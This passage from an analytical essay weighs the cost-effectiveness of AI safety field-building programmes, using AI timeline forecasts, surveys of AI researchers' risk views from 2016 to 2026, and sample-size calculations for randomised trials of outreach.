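The modellers noted that an earlier arrival of very capable AI would be a reason for a higher discount. Forecasts have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. During the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecast dates were slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

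If those dates are right, an undergraduate who starts on the path to a PhD now will finish in about 2034, several years after AI has taken over most programming. The group regards AI that can write software as a step towards AI that might make human safety researchers redundant, though the first does not necessarily do so.

A higher discount rate doesn't capture this very well, since even at 30% a year, research done in 2034 keeps some value. If human research instead stops adding much after two years, the student who is eight years from a doctorate contributes almost nothing. The professional events keep about 36% of their benefit, which leaves the social at roughly 10,000 QARYs per $1 million and the workshop at 1,200. Paying the scientist still yields 170, because all the work happens in the first year. Short forecasts therefore make programs for professionals look better relative to those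 for undergraduates, and they improve the relative standing of direct funding even more.

Short forecasts also weaken the case for professors, because how soon someone can begin safety research matters more than how senior they are. A professor who needs a year to win a grant and another to recruit students would have only just started by the end of the two years, and a role weight of 10 makes little sense if it depends on students who have not yet graduated. A company scientist, or a PhD student with a year left and a suitable project, could contribute sooner.

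However, a median date of mid-2028 leaves a 50% chance that the change comes later, perhaps much later. A funder who accepts the forecast should value student programmes much less, but not at zero. Stipends were already far behind the workshop at the 20% discount, so the workshop would stay ahead if their value were halved. Halving would matter more when comparing stipends with paying a scientist, because it would reduce stipends from 340 to 170, equal to the scientist's figure.

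## Whether outreach or AI progress changed researchers' views

In the year after the first Alignment Workshop in February 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, newspapers covered two open letters about the dangers of AI, governments began to discuss regulation, and AI safety groups advertised more jobs and grants. If a professor who attended was running a safety project by 2025, the workshop could have caused it, but so could any of these other events.

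Outreach and AI progress could also have worked together. ChatGPT might have made the professor worried enough to accept the invitation, and the workshop might have provided a problem to work on. If the project depended on both, removing either would have prevented it, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the change was due to outreach. A funder needs to know how many such projects would exist with the same progress in AI but no workshop.

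### Researchers' opinions since 2016

The longest record of researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it surveyed authors from six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 respondents in 2022 (17% of the people contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%).

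The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also rated how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
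|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose most between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and nearly all recent outreach programmes. Gates had interviewed 97 people by then, far too few to change an average across thousands of authors. The earlier meetings in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar may have contributed to the rise, and six years of progress in deep learning may have too.

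More surprisingly, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, even though ChatGPT had come out and they had brought their forecast forward by 13 years. This suggests that faster progress was not enough to make them more afraid of AI. Support for more safety research rose by only two points, though this may understate the change. Respondents compared the ideal priority with the current one, so those who answered "more" in both years may have wanted a higher level in 2023.

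Outreach can't explain much of the record either. Gates's interviews and the first Alignment Workshop involved at most 177 people, less than 1% of the 18,459 authors whom the 2023 survey reached by email. With the about 300 guests at CAIS's 2022 social, the total is still under 3%. Participants may have influenced students and colleagues, but they are unlikely to have done so on a large scale within a year.

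The published series also stops in October 2023, before Arkose's first call and seven of the eight Alignment Workshops. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Those results would be more relevant to outreach than any in the table.

Other surveys are hard to fit into the series because they asked different questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey sent to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The 2019 team had reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so the apparent fall in researchers' concern after 2016 and its later rise may not be real.

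UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a larger survey than AI Impacts', in which over 4,000 researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not their main concern. This does not necessarily contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which 86% of AI Impacts' respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at only 4%, which increases the risk of non-response bias.

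Some researchers dislike the extinction questions. Tim van Erven, who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. This is a good reason not to treat the 5% median as a forecast, but it is less of a problem for measuring change, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, so committed worriers don't explain the figure.

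Researchers seem to have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differed, so the gap of at least 15 points is only a rough guide to the change.

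Outreach expanded over those three years, but people whom no outreach group had contacted were worried too, according to a poll of the general public in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Researchers also heard warnings through the news. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Paul Christiano's statement that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano had argued that AI takeover was a risk to 80 researchers at the first Alignment Workshop, and his warning could now reach far more researchers through news coverage.

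In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Some signatories explained their concern. Stephanie Chan described being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", and Dawn Song cited her own group's tests of AI hacking. These explanations support the view that AI progress changed minds, but people explaining why they signed would probably give their best argument rather than recall who first persuaded them to take AI risk seriously.

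Outreach also tries to change what researchers work on, not only their opinions. In 2023, 54% of the people AI Impacts surveyed called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other AI problems. News and new models may be enough to worry a professor, who could still need to talk to a specialist to find a suitable project. The case for crediting outreach is therefore stronger for some particular projects than for the general rise in concern.

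### Familiarity and concern

If researchers are sceptical because they don't know the case for AI risk, explaining the arguments should reduce their scepticism. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested part of this idea by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors. About 10% answered. The 111 respondents rated their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and their agreement with statements about risk.

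Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's question about shutdown, were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30). Both relationships are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity with instrumental convergence had almost no relationship with their answers.

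Learning about instrumental convergence may make people more worried, but worried people also read more about AI safety. A third factor, such as a job in the field, could cause both. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the ERA:AI fellowship, where Field did the study. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If the safety researchers also scored two points higher on familiarity, this group alone could produce a correlation of nearly −0.2.

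The survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None changed people's views significantly. Only 87 people, about 22 per reading, got past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a much weaker attempt at persuasion than a call. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that unfamiliarity keeps researchers sceptical.

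The 2022 AI Impacts data have the same limitation. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers who had thought more about very capable AI were more concerned about it, but they weren't randomly assigned to think about it, so the extra thought may not have caused the concern.

### How people say they entered the field

People who already work on AI risk often describe outreach as an important influence on their careers. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Asya, a grantmaker there, reported the results in a 2026 post arguing that more people should do capacity-building, the funder's term for field-building. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Asya's team funded.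 Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

Asya also collected eight career histories, in which personal encouragement and in-person events come up repeatedly. Max had worried about human-level AI since high school but had not known that anyone worked on the problem. At a retreat he met someone who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp. He had planned to stay in the San Francisco Bay Area for three days but stayed for six weeks, and the job led to an internship. Catherine applied for a fellowship because someone in a university group told them to. Asya suspects that meeting others at a similar stage makes a career change seem possible to someone who had only read about the subject online.

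These histories are more persuasive than the percentages because they describe a chain of events. It is hard to see how Max would have got that particular job without the retreat, but he might have found another way into the field a year later. One person Asya quotes credits a grant and a fellowship with a faster start, but adds, "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless".

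The main weakness of Coefficient Giving's survey is that it mostly covered people who had joined the field or were close to it. Suppose 200 researchers attend a workshop, and ten of them later work on safety and credit the workshop. A survey of safety researchers would count those ten but miss how the event affected the other 190. And if ten out of 200 similar researchers who did not attend also moved into safety, the workshop had no effect on the total, even though the ten attendees credited it.

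Audiences can also hold very different views from the researchers whom outreach is meant to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 40–60% before the event. The median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 5% on a similar question. Anyone who compared the two groups only after the event would have wrongly attributed this gap to the speakers.

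Asya's evidence is also of little use for understanding established researchers. All eight histories begin at school or university, when people have less to give up than professors do. Even Marius Hobbhahn's begins with someone giving him a book about superintelligence in his first week as a student.

### A trial with a real comparison group

A randomised trial could separate the effect of outreach from that of AI progress, because new models and news stories would affect both groups. An organisation like Arkose could take a list of conference authors, email a random half to offer a call, and not contact the rest. A year later, it would compare how many people in each half had started safety research.

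The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose that 2.3% of those emailed respond, as with Arkose, and that 15% of these act because of the call, the share of Gates's interviewees who reported a new action. Suppose also that 2% of researchers would act anyway. In the emailed group, the call adds 0.023 × 0.15, or about 0.35 percentage points, so 2.345% act compared with 2% in the other group. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

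n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who act in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The trial would need about 28,000 authors per group, or 56,000 in total, three times as many as AI Impacts could reach from a year of papers at six venues. At 500 emails a week, Arkose would have needed more than a year to contact the outreach group.

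The trial has to be so large because almost everyone in the emailed group ignores the email. Of the 28,000, about 640 respond and 97 act because of the call, but another 560 would have acted without it. Chance alone could easily make the number who act differ by 30 or 40 between two groups of this size.

Randomising people after they respond would allow a much smaller trial. The organisation would offer half of them a call now and the other half a call in a year. With the same assumptions, 17% of the first group would act, compared with 2% of the second. The formula gives 56 people per group, or about 60 with a small margin. Finding 120 respondents would take about 5,200 emails, which Arkose could have sent in six months or less. It eventually held 179 calls with people it had emailed, so it had enough participants for this trial.

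These assumptions are optimistic, though. Gates's 15% probably includes people who would have done something new anyway. If only 5% act because of the call, the trial would need about 270 people per group and about 23,000 emails. People who answer an email about AI safety are also more likely than others to be moving towards the subject already. If 10% of them would act anyway and the call raises that to 25%, the trial would need about 100 people per group.

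Payment could help with recruitment. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly offered $50 to 5% of its email list and nothing to another 5%. The payment raised the response rate substantially, so AI Impacts then offered it to everyone. Doubling the response rate would cut the size of the email trial by about three-quarters if the call worked as well on people who came for the money, but that may be too strong an assumption.

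The smaller trial leaves out people who are annoyed by the email and never reply. People in the waiting group may look for advice elsewhere, which would make the call seem less useful. Members of the same research group may also talk to one another, so the organiser should assign them to the same trial group. For workshops, FAR.AI could draw lots among equally suitable applicants when it has more of them than places.

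### Outcomes that need no survey

Papers are the easiest outcome to count, and nobody in the trial would have to fill in a form. Someone who doesn't know which group an author was in could read each paper and judge whether it addresses a safety problem. Reading the methods as well as the abstract would help to catch old projects relabelled as safety work. But a paper can take a year or more to appear, so a trial that stopped at twelve months would miss much of the effect.

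Grants would often show a change sooner. Several funders publish each grant's recipient and purpose, though these lists leave out professors who applied and were rejected. New students take longer to appear but are stronger evidence, because a professor who advertises a PhD place in AI safety, or whose new student chooses a thesis on it, has committed several years of the group's work. University web pages and thesis titles record much of this. The organiser should decide in advance which results count, since someone who searches enough lists will eventually find one where the called group did better by chance.

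The timing of the count also matters. If a call typically brings work forward by three months or less, as Arkose's survey suggested, the group that received calls would be ahead for a few months until the others caught up. Counting every six months for three years would distinguish a temporary lead from a lasting change, but only if some of the waiting group agreed to wait the full three years for their call.
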